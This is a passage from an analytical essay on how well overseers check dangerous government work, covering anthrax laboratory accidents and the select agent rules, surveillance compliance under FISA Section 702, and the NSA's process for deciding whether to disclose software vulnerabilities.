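Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak on site only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced together a list of victims from a government compensation list, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) documents 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

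Contaminated meat would make people ill wherever they ate it, while a cloud would infect those downwind at a particular time, so the team mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it.

Five men who lived and worked elsewhere helped to establish the date of the release. They had attended army reserve classes at a base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April, and had gone home each evening. The first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April. Airport weather records showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

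A single day's exposure to spores could account for every case, even though people went on falling ill for six weeks, because some monkeys in earlier experiments had fallen ill as long as 90 days after breathing in spores. The six weeks of cases had seemed to favour the meat story, since bad meat might still have been on sale, but the autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

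The map does not show what went wrong inside Compound 19. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats the usual account, in which someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it before the machines ran again. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, gives much the same account in his memoirs, though he was not in Sverdlovsk at the time. If this account is right, an ordinary maintenance lapse caused the largest documented outbreak of inhaled anthrax.

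The concealment probably caused additional deaths, though nobody can say how many. If the army had warned the city's doctors on 2 April, the doctors would have had two days before the first recorded illness to start giving antibiotics to people downwind. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, and at least 41 of the 66 deaths came after that date. Medical teams then disinfected kitchens, tested meat and gave antibiotics to patients' households. From mid-April, the city vaccinated most adults in the worst-hit district, which may have saved some of them. Governments and scientists abroad argued for 13 years over whether the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, while the Soviets secretly expanded their weapons programme.

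Meselson's method worked because the deaths from the accident formed a pattern that could be mapped. A leak that infects nobody leaves no such pattern, so evidence about everyday practice has to come from inspectors and the laboratories' own reports.

### The anthrax letters and the rules that followed

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to Infection Control Today. The FBI first suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He sued, and the government settled for about $5.8 million. By then the FBI suspected Bruce Ivins instead, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same institute. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges, and in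 2010 the FBI closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

Much of the scientific evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters included a few rare mutants. Investigators tested about a thousand laboratory samples for four of the mutations, and only eight samples had all four. The FBI traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's charge. In 2011 a National Academies committee, which had reviewed the science at the FBI's request, found that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI had other evidence, such as his unusual late hours alone in the laboratory before the letters were sent, but more than a hundred people had access to the spores in the flask, and the case never went to trial.

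Ivins's guilt is therefore likely but unproved. The evidence that the sender was an insider of some kind is stronger, because the strain was one that American defence laboratories used. In 2011 a panel that had read Ivins's psychiatric records reported that his history should have disqualified him from secret work, and that the Army could have learned of it by asking. Staff vetting, one of the better arguments for keeping dangerous technology in government hands, seems to have failed at one of the places that needed it most.

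Congress responded by extending the Federal Select Agent Program, which had covered only transfers of dangerous microbes, to their possession and use. Select agents are microbes and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and ricin, that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, runs the programme jointly with an inspection service in the Agriculture Department. A laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent, the FBI checks everyone who will have access, and inspectors visit before each three-year registration begins.

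Because the programme was created in response to terrorism, its inspectors concentrated on theft. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) reports that laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent their time counting vials and checking that nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert". Yet nobody had reported a theft since reporting began in 2003. Agriculture officials said that it was much easier to check a lock than to tell whether people were working safely.

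### Three lapses in 2014

The failures that came to light in 2014 were lapses in handling and storage, not thefts. In June a CDC laboratory in Atlanta gave colleagues with less protective equipment anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead, and CDC first estimated that about 75 staff might have been exposed. Another CDC laboratory had sent the Agriculture Department a mild bird flu virus contaminated with H5N1, a strain that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. The recipients reported the problem in May, after their chickens died, but CDC's leaders did not hear of it for six weeks. Then on 1 July a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room that the Food and Drug Administration used near Washington. At least two of the vials held live virus, although international agreement allows smallpox to be kept at only two sites in the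 world.

Nobody fell ill in any of these cases. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that CDC closed the two laboratories temporarily and stopped shipping high-hazard material. More worryingly, no inspector found any of the three problems. A CDC scientist noticed bacteria growing on plates about to be thrown away, the poultry researchers noticed dead birds, and someone found the smallpox while clearing out a cold room.

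### Dugway

The next failure emerged on 22 May 2015, when a private company told CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a sample it had received from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that supplied other laboratories with killed spores for biodefence research. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004, testing each one after irradiation and issuing a "death certificate". When it retested the 33 batches still in stock with a new CDC procedure, 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, but there were no known infections.

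A few live spores in a large batch are easy to miss. If a batch contains k live spores and the test uses up a fraction f of it, the chance of missing them all is about

(1 − f)^k.

In a hypothetical batch containing ten live spores, a test of 5% of the batch would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. Only testing the entire batch would rule out live spores, and that would leave nothing to ship. The Army's investigators therefore criticised the rules for requiring a certainty that no practical test could provide. They also could not tell whether Dugway's tests had missed live spores or damaged spores had recovered in storage.

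Two official inquiries differed on whether staff had followed the rules. The Pentagon's 30-day review, published in July 2015, found no single cause. Inside Defense quotes its conclusion that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly" and that the protocols themselves were deficient. Five months later, the Army's investigators reported that staff had not always followed the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents behind the death certificates. They found a "culture of complacency" dating back to at least 2008. Managers had played down earlier mishaps to headquarters or blamed outsiders.

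The Army's account deserves more weight on this point because its team had more time and was looking specifically at who was responsible. The team faulted twelve people, including two former commanders, but could not show that their failures had caused the shipments. Better discipline might not have prevented the shipments if the test was too weak.

Earlier inspections had missed these problems. Inspectors came only every two or three years, and laboratories prepared heavily for announced visits and cut back their work during them. The inspectors read procedures and checked the condition of the building, but they did not review how the laboratory made its product. The Army's team could test things for itself, which NASA's safety staff had been unable to do. It took its own samples and found contamination outside the primary containment in one laboratory. CDC inspected again and, by the end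 of August, had suspended Dugway's registration for all select agents.

The number of similar incidents elsewhere is unknown. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) could not determine how often laboratories failed to kill samples completely between 2003 and 2015.

### The halt at Fort Detrick

In July 2019 the CDC suspended all select agent work at the Army's Fort Detrick institute, where Ivins had worked. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the institute's waste water. Inspectors found faults in the replacement system and staff who were not following procedures. The Army said that nothing dangerous had escaped. Some work resumed in November, and the institute fully reopened in March 2020.

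CDC, a civilian health agency, stopped work at one of the military's main biodefence laboratories for months, contrary to the compliance model. This is good evidence that one part of government can stop another when it has the legal power and a separate chain of command. The public learned less than it might have because CDC at first declined to give details, citing national security.

### When the inspector owns the laboratory

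CDC is less well placed to judge its own laboratories. GAO's 2017 audit criticised the Select Agent Program because its two parts sit within CDC and the Agriculture Department, which both own laboratories registered with the program. To address this, Agriculture inspectors were supposed to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories from 2012, and CDC inspectors were supposed to lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's from March 2015. Agriculture inspectors nevertheless led at least three inspections of their own department's laboratories by the end of that year. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the new rule.

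Even if CDC and the Department of Agriculture fully swapped inspections, each would be judging an agency that would soon judge it. CDC inspectors also continued to help inspect CDC laboratories because they knew more about human diseases than their Agriculture colleagues. Access to expertise is also the main argument for the arrangement, since an inspector who works near leading microbiologists can ask them about an unfamiliar technique.

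GAO suspected that the programme treated federal laboratories leniently, but its evidence varies in strength. From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations, and only one, which must have been Dugway's, was federal. But only about 15% of registered laboratories were federal in 2015, so ten chosen at random would include at most one federal laboratory more than half the time.

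As of 2017, no federal laboratory had ever paid a fine for breaking the rules, although fines can reach $500,000 per violation. The health department's inspector general had decided not to fine federal laboratories because the money would only move from one government account to another and because other measures seemed to work better. In the compliance model, a federal laboratory's chance of a fine from the health department was therefore zero. Texas A&M, a state university, paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report an infected worker and other exposures. The programme had also referred various laboratories to the inspector general for failing to kill samples, but it did not refer the health department's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014.

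GAO records that the agencies have since carried out all eleven of its recommendations. Before each inspection, they now check that neither agency is leading the inspection of its own laboratories, and an outside review of the programme's independence finished in 2019. These are real improvements, but both halves of the programme remain inside the same two agencies.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which owns none of the laboratories it oversees, took on this work after a smallpox outbreak in 1978. At first it did not lead the regulation of animal diseases. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped, probably through leaking drains, from Pirbright, a site shared by a state-funded institute and a private vaccine company. The environment department both regulated the site and funded work there. It had discussed new pipes with the institute and the company, but they had not agreed who would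 pay. Britain then moved the regulation of animal diseases to the executive.

### What the release reports can show

The Select Agent Program has published yearly figures since 2016, but it doesn't name the laboratories. WKYC noted that the program's first report did not even identify Dugway, although the shipments had been in the news for a year.

The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024 records 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. A "release" includes any exposure at work, such as a needle-stick injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and none that year made anyone ill. Registered laboratories accounted for 83 of the releases. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that handle a patient's sample as routine and then find something dangerous in it. These laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who needed medical follow-up,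 so unidentified microbes exposed far more people than deliberate research did.

The reports do not divide releases by type of owner, so they cannot show whether government, university or private laboratories are safer. They do show how the work is divided:

| Owner | Share of registered laboratories, 2024 | Access approvals for staff | Laboratories at the highest containment level |
|---|---|---|---|
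| Federal government | 13% | 2,763 | 5 |
| State and local government | 29% | 972 | 0 |
| Universities | 36% | 3,517 | 2 |
| Companies | 17% | 1,221 | 0 |
| Private non-profit bodies | 5% | 752 | 1 |

Federal laboratories are few but large. They hold 30% of the access approvals and include most of the laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses. If they had reported 18 of the 83 releases, or 22%, their release rate would be above average per laboratory but below average per approved person. A fair comparison would also require the number of hours people spent on dangerous work, which the reports do not give. The programme could settle part of the question by publishing the number of releases from federal laboratories.

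Laboratories can fail to notice or report incidents. In 2015, routine blood tests showed that three laboratory workers had been infected at some point without anyone knowing of an accident, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2016). CDC has also suspected that some laboratories that report no incidents for years are having them but not reporting them.

The count also depends on definitions. The programme says that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. In 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died after working with a weakened strain of plague, but the programme does not count his death because the rules exempted that strain.

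### Rules and closures in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the government removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people mostly catch from livestock, from the select agent list. These species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 discoveries of listed agents in samples that laboratories reported to CDC's half of the programme in 2024. Hospital laboratories often come across these bacteria unexpectedly, so reported releases will probably fall in the next figures even if nobody works more safely.

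On 29 April 2025 the health department stopped work at the Integrated Research Facility, a National Institutes of Health laboratory at Fort Detrick that studies Ebola and other deadly viruses. The department blamed problems among contract staff that had damaged the facility's safety culture. Press reports said that one researcher had made a hole in a colleague's protective gear. If so, the danger again came from someone who had passed the checks. The laboratory's owner ordered the halt, which shows that an agency will sometimes stop its own work, though outsiders had little way to check its reasons.

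Inspections continued through 2025, but a government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November slowed them. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 inspection reports that year, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days. It had met the target every time in the previous three years. The shutdown caused nineteen of the twenty late reports. The delay was probably not very dangerous, because inspectors tell a laboratory about serious hazards immediately. They issued two urgent findings in 2025, both on time.

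In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a microbe more harmful, until officials had written a stricter policy. They missed the September deadline. The order also calls for grant terms that could cut off an institution's federal research funding for up to five years if it breaks the rules. That penalty would be severe for a university but much less of a threat to a federal laboratory, which gets most of its money through its own department's budget.

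## Court and compliance records of intelligence agencies

The yearly reports on dangerous microbes give the number of releases but not the hours worked. Surveillance agencies have better records in this respect because their computers log most searches and a court requires them to report breaches. Outsiders can therefore sometimes compare the number of breaches with the number of searches. These are breaches of law, such as reading the wrong person's email, and the records show whether a secret agency obeys a rule when outsiders can check.

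### Before there was a court

Frank Church's Senate committee, which sat in 1975 and 1976, could read files that no outsider had seen. It found that the NSA and its military predecessors had collected copies of international telegrams from three companies for thirty years. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters. The FBI had tried to break up political groups, and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as a suggestion to kill himself. No judge had approved any of this. The committee was looking for abuses, so its findings can't show what share of the agencies' work was lawful, but programmes that ran for decades clearly involved more than a few rogue officers.

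President Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons in 1970, but a CIA chemist kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people, in a Washington laboratory. The agency's leaders said they learned of it only in 1975.

Congress responded by creating its two intelligence committees and, in 1978, the surveillance court. For the next two decades, nothing on the scale of the telegram programme came to light. In October 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without going to the court. Only a few judges and members of Congress knew about this until The New York Times revealed it in 2005. The court had constrained the agencies only while the president was willing to use it. It began supervising the programme in 2007, and the next year Congress passed Section 702, which authorised much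 of the same surveillance.

### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification with rules on whom agencies may target, how they must handle Americans' information and when they may search what they have collected. The court checks these rules against the statute and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. If it approves them, the government can order phone and internet companies to help for up to a year.

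Suppose an NSA analyst wants the emails of an arms dealer in Yemen. The analyst records why the dealer is probably a foreigner abroad and what intelligence the emails might contain, and colleagues check the request. The dealer's email company then hands over the messages. If the dealer writes to a cousin in Ohio, the NSA gets those messages too, without a warrant. The FBI receives the communications of only a few per cent of targets, but if the dealer is one of them, an agent can search for the cousin by name. Critics want to require a warrant for that search.

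Breaches may come to light when software flags that a target's phone has entered the United States or an analyst reports a mistake. Lawyers from the Justice Department and the Director's office also review targeting decisions and check samples of FBI searches. The government must report any breach to the court, whose judges can demand an explanation, order the agency to delete data or refuse the next certification. But the judges don't inspect anything themselves, and in 2013 Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told The Washington Post that the court had no capacity to investigate breaches and had to rely on what the government told it.

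### The counts

The NSA's best-known audit became public only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied it. The Washington Post published it in August 2013. It listed 2,776 incidents in the year to March 2012 in which staff at the NSA's Washington-area sites had collected, stored, searched or shared protected communications without authority. Most were unintentional, and many involved foreigners whose phones the NSA was still monitoring when they arrived in the United States.

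The NSA replied that its staff ran about 20 million database searches a month, which works out to one incident for every 86,000 searches. That comparison makes the agency look better than it should, because many of the incidents were not searches and the audit left out the agency's other sites. A single incident could also be large, and one involved 3,032 files of call records that the court had ordered the NSA to destroy.

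The court's 2011 ruling dealt with collection that the NSA had not properly described to it. Under Section 702 the agency was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year. About a tenth came from the cables that carry internet traffic, where its equipment sometimes captured a whole bundle of messages because one mentioned a target. The NSA manually reviewed a sample of about 50,000 transactions, from which Judge John Bates estimated that it was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that the agency's handling of these messages violated both the statute and the Constitution. He noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme.

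The FBI had a worse record. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed about 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. Agents had searched for people arrested at protests, crime victims and, in one batch, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI reported at most 4.7 million searches for Americans' information in the two years to November 2021, so at least 6% were improper. The true rate was probably much higher, because FBI auditors later found that only 82% of a sample of searches from before the FBI's reforms had followed the rules.

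Official statements usually give a compliance rate instead of a count. In April 2026 the staff of the privacy board, PCLOB, published a *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). It found that more than 99.8% of targeting complied with the rules, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). According to the news digest *IC Oversight & Authorities* (2026), the report also put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5% and found that the FBI's searches for Americans had fallen from 57,000 to 7,400.

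| Record | Breaches | Out of | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA audit, year to March 2012 | 2,776 incidents | About 240 million searches | About 0.001% |
| Court ruling, 2011 | Up to 56,000 domestic messages a year | More than 250 million messages | About 0.02% |
| FBI searches, 2020 and early 2021 | About 278,000 | At most 4.7 million over two years | At least 6% |
| FBI searches, 2026 staff report | About 110, implied by the rate | 7,400 | 1.5% |

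Officials tend to quote the last column and critics the second. Both can be right, because

breaches = volume × breach rate,

and the volumes are enormous. In 2011 more than 99.9% of the messages collected were not purely domestic, yet a judge found part of the programme unconstitutional.

The rates also measure compliance with different rules. Targeting compliance depends on whether a target, such as the arms dealer, was really a foreigner abroad. An agency can have a 99.8% targeting compliance rate while FBI agents search for his cousin without a good reason. A rate also counts every breach equally, though looking up 19,000 political donors is much more serious than monitoring a phone for an hour after its owner lands in New York.

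### Why the FBI's searches fell

Until mid-2021 the FBI's search system included Section 702 data by default, so agents running routine name checks often searched it without meaning to. The FBI then changed the software so that agents had to choose to include the data. It also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and later a written reason before an agent could open the results.

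The FBI's searches for Americans' information fell from at most 3.4 million in the year ending in November 2021 to about 204,000 the following year. About 1.9 million of the earlier searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers, but the number fell by 86% even without them. In the auditors' samples, compliance rose from 82% to 96%. In 2024, Congress passed a law that wrote some of the FBI's new approval rules into statute. The law made 56 changes to Section 702, according to CyberScoop's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB)* page.

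The improvement is so large that most of it must be real, but part of it may depend on what counts as a search. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that a filter in one FBI system had let staff pick out particular people's messages without the system logging a search. The drop in searches also does harm if agents now skip some that would have exposed a spy or warned the victim of a hack.

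### Errors in wiretap applications

To wiretap someone inside the United States, the FBI must show the court probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power. The target isn't there to object, so since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim in the application.

In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation.

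The Page case could have been unusually bad, so Horowitz's staff checked 29 other applications from eight field offices. In March 2020 they reported that the supporting files for four were missing. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported claims, an average of about 20 each. The court had approved all 29. The FBI had been running its own accuracy reviews for years, but it told field offices in advance which applications it would check, so agents had time to find missing documents, much the same weakness as in the announced inspections at Dugway.

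Most of the errors in the 29 applications were minor. The Justice Department found 209 and judged four of them material. The department was judging its own work, but it is plausible that most of the errors were wrong dates and missing documents. The audit is better evidence of the FBI's ordinary practice than the Page inquiry, because nobody chose these applications for their errors.

### MI5's unlawful data

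British law requires MI5, the domestic security service, to delete intercepted data when it no longer needs it. MI5 kept such data in a computer system where staff could copy files into shared areas, and it lost track of where the copies were and when it should delete them. People inside MI5 had warned about this for years before the agency told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees surveillance, in February 2019. The commissioner called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful".

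Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019. It also ruled that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries despite signs of trouble. Ministers, and later judges, had approved warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked. The tribunal declined to cancel the warrants because doing so would harm national security, and it awarded no compensation.

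Britain's system of approving each intrusive warrant in advance did not catch this, because a judge who reads a warrant application can't see what happens to the data afterwards. Inspectors could have seen the problem, but MI5 did not tell them where to look. Once the commissioner knew, he sent in inspectors and made future approvals depend on repairs, and MI5 improved its own system within months.

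### The CIA and the Senate

The Senate Intelligence Committee began an inquiry into the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme in 2009, after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its files, more than six million pages, on computers in a CIA-controlled building. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later told the Senate that in 2010 the CIA had removed more than 900 documents or pages that her staff had already received.

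In January 2014 CIA employees searched the part of the network reserved for the Senate Intelligence Committee, because they suspected that its staff had obtained an internal CIA review. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network, and that three of them had not been candid in interviews. The CIA had also accused Senate staff of a crime in a report to the Justice Department that relied on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised, but a review board he appointed recommended no discipline.

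In December 2014, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. It concluded that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress, the White House and the Justice Department about how brutal the interrogations were and how well they worked. The CIA accepted some of the criticisms but denied systematically misleading anyone, and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the finding that the methods had produced no unique intelligence. The search of the committee's computers, however, is undisputed. The CIA treated its overseers as a security threat, even though Congress funded the agency and had the right to full information.

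### Which checks changed behaviour

Because every certification expires, the surveillance court comes close to having the power to halt work, the compliance model's strongest check. After Bates's ruling in October 2011, the NSA rewrote its procedures, and he approved them by the end of November. In 2016 the government admitted that analysts had been searching the cable data for information about Americans, which the new procedures forbade. The court delayed its next approval, and in April 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

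Written rules had less effect on the FBI. In 2018 Judge James Boasberg found its search procedures inadequate. The government lost its appeal in 2019, and the FBI agreed to make agents record their reasons for searches. Hundreds of thousands of improper searches followed. The number fell sharply only after the FBI's software stopped including Section 702 data by default, although the court's continuing pressure and the approaching renewal of Section 702 gave the FBI good reasons to make that change.

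President Obama ended the CIA's interrogation programme in January 2009, so the Senate inquiry did not stop it. But the inquiry did influence a 2015 law that limits interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual, and a future president can't set that law aside by issuing an order.

### How things stand in 2026

The government claims that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). The provision was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress first extended it to 30 April (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*). The House passed a second extension, to 12 June, by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). It then left for a recess on 11 June without passing a third (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Democratic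 support had collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

A company might refuse to carry out surveillance that the court approved before the lapse. But Yahoo tried this during a similar gap in 2008 and the court ordered it to comply, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* on 20 November that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics were holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement.

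If Congress doesn't renew the law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the court's last approval expires on 17 March 2027. Most of the surveillance could not continue under individual orders, because the government had about 292,000 targets in 2024 and the court handles only a few hundred individual applications a year. But a lapse could weaken oversight more than it reduces spying. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Under such an order, surveillance might proceed without a judge approving its rules, and someone would probably challenge it in court. Congress also debated renewal without a public version of the court's March order. Senators had asked for one within 15 days, but the Congressional Research Service could find none as of 22 June.

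PCLOB, which should be an independent source on compliance, still has only one member, Beth Williams. In May 2025 Judge Walton ruled that the firing of the other two was illegal. *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*, in The Record, quotes his warning that such a power would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The D.C. Circuit (2025) let the firings stand during the appeal and framed the question as whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove members at all. The case was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to rule for the board's independence.

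The board needs three members to act. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, Travis LeBlanc, one of the two fired members, says that Williams, the only remaining member, can speak only for herself and cannot issue a board report. The April 2026 report was therefore a staff report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Wyden's complaint that Williams, a former Trump appointee, had told Trump to do more warrantless spying. A spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted the rules for such reports in October 2024, before the firings. Those rules address the charge that the staff had no authority to publish, but no member from another party had a vote on the report. Its compliance rates are also based on what the agencies and the Justice Department recorded.

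The bodies that make those records have changed too. In May 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, closed the office whose auditors had measured the rise from 82% to 96%, and moved its work to another division. Horowitz was not among the inspectors general dismissed that January, but he left for the Federal Reserve in the summer. Some vacancies have since been filled. *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Senate approved a group of oversight officials in August 2026, several of them to lead agencies that the administration had shrunk or otherwise weakened.

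### From lawful surveillance to technical safety

Some of these breaches are direct evidence about technical competence, because the agencies did not understand their own equipment. In 2009 the NSA told the court that a system for checking daily phone records against an alert list had been violating the court's orders. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the court's standard of suspicion. The agency's director said that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system. The NSA's cable equipment also collected more than the court had been told to expect, and MI5 could not find all its copies of data. A laboratory that lost track of its samples in this way would be dangerous even if its staff were honest.

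The NSA also developed some habits that would help with any hazardous technology. It logged searches, had staff report their own mistakes and roughly quadrupled its compliance staff in the four years after the 2009 failure. Naval Reactors similarly relies on staff to report small faults. But surveillance rules are easier to audit than most safety rules, because reviewers can usually establish afterwards whether a target was an American, while they may have no such test for whether a new machine is safe.

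Compliance figures also leave out theft almost entirely. An agency can limit its searches to people it is allowed to search for and still fail to protect its files or hacking tools. Snowden copied many classified documents in 2012 and 2013, while the NSA was reporting very low rates of unlawful surveillance.

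## Hacking tools and encryption standards: what leaks and later disclosures show

A stolen document can embarrass an agency or expose its sources, but anyone who obtains a stolen hacking tool can also use it. In the years after the Snowden leaks, the NSA and the CIA lost collections of such tools. Outsiders learned of the losses because someone put the material online, which gave them a rare look at how secret agencies store dangerous tools.

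### Breaking and protecting communications

The NSA's two jobs, intercepting foreign communications and protecting American ones, now conflict because Americans and foreign targets often use the same software. A Russian general and a hospital in Ohio may use the same operating system, and any security flaw in it exposes both. In the Second World War, each army had its own cipher machines, so breaking a German machine did not make American ones less secure.

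NSA (2026) still presents eavesdropping and defense as a single mission in its press releases. There is a good argument for that, since codebreakers know which codes are likely to fail, and an agency that watches foreign hackers can warn people about their methods. But the two sides will sometimes want opposite things, and the same director decides between them. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended making the defensive side a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and eavesdropping directorates in 2016, although it set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

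The conflict is sharpest over software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what a system should prevent, such as reading another user's files. Security specialists call a flaw the maker doesn't know about a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, who will probably issue a repair, called a patch, that protects everyone who installs it, including the agency's foreign targets. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into those targets, which leaves the software's other users exposed.

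In rough terms, secrecy is worthwhile only if

V > (r + s) × H,

where V is the value of the intelligence, r is the chance that someone else finds the flaw, s is the chance that someone steals the agency's knowledge of it, and H is the harm that would follow. An agency can estimate V fairly well from its own reports. It knows much less about r and s, and other people suffer most of H.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

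The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" here means agencies' interests). The process dates from a secret 2010 policy, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The White House published a fuller charter in November 2017.

The charter gives ten bodies seats on a review board: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and runs the secretariat.

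If the NSA finds a flaw in a popular web browser, the secretariat notifies the other members within one working day. They then have five working days to say whether they have a stake in the decision. Members with a stake have about a week to agree with the NSA on whether to tell the browser's maker. If they can't agree, the board votes, and an agency that objects to the result can take it to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the maker should hear within seven working days if possible. Each year, the board must reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret.

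Members are supposed to consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. They are supposed to weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and whether another method would serve as well. They also consider how the government's relations with companies and allies would be affected if its knowledge of the flaw came out. The charter states that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

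But a flaw can bypass the board if an agreement with a foreign government or a private supplier restricts what the agency may share, or if the flaw concerns certain sensitive operations. A classified annex sets out these exceptions. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor for a way into the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret therefore has some reason to buy only the use of a tool. The board's chair still learns about the excepted flaws, and its members learn how many there are.

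Very little is public about the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. It did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them, or how serious the other 9% were. A 2019 law requires a yearly count, and the first to become public, for 2023, reported 39 disclosures. Ten of those were flaws the government had decided to keep secret at an earlier review, which is some evidence that the reconsideration works. The report omitted the number of flaws the government kept that year. It would have kept about three if the 29 new disclosures were 91% of the new cases, and 29 if they were half.

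Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process tilts towards secrecy. He is a privacy researcher who has advised Senator Wyden, a long-standing critic of the agencies. The board's membership partly supports his argument, since several of the ten bodies want to use flaws themselves and none represents only ordinary users. But Commerce and Treasury have reason to worry about companies and banks, and without knowing how many flaws are kept secret, outsiders can't tell how often those concerns prevail.

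### How long a secret flaw lasts

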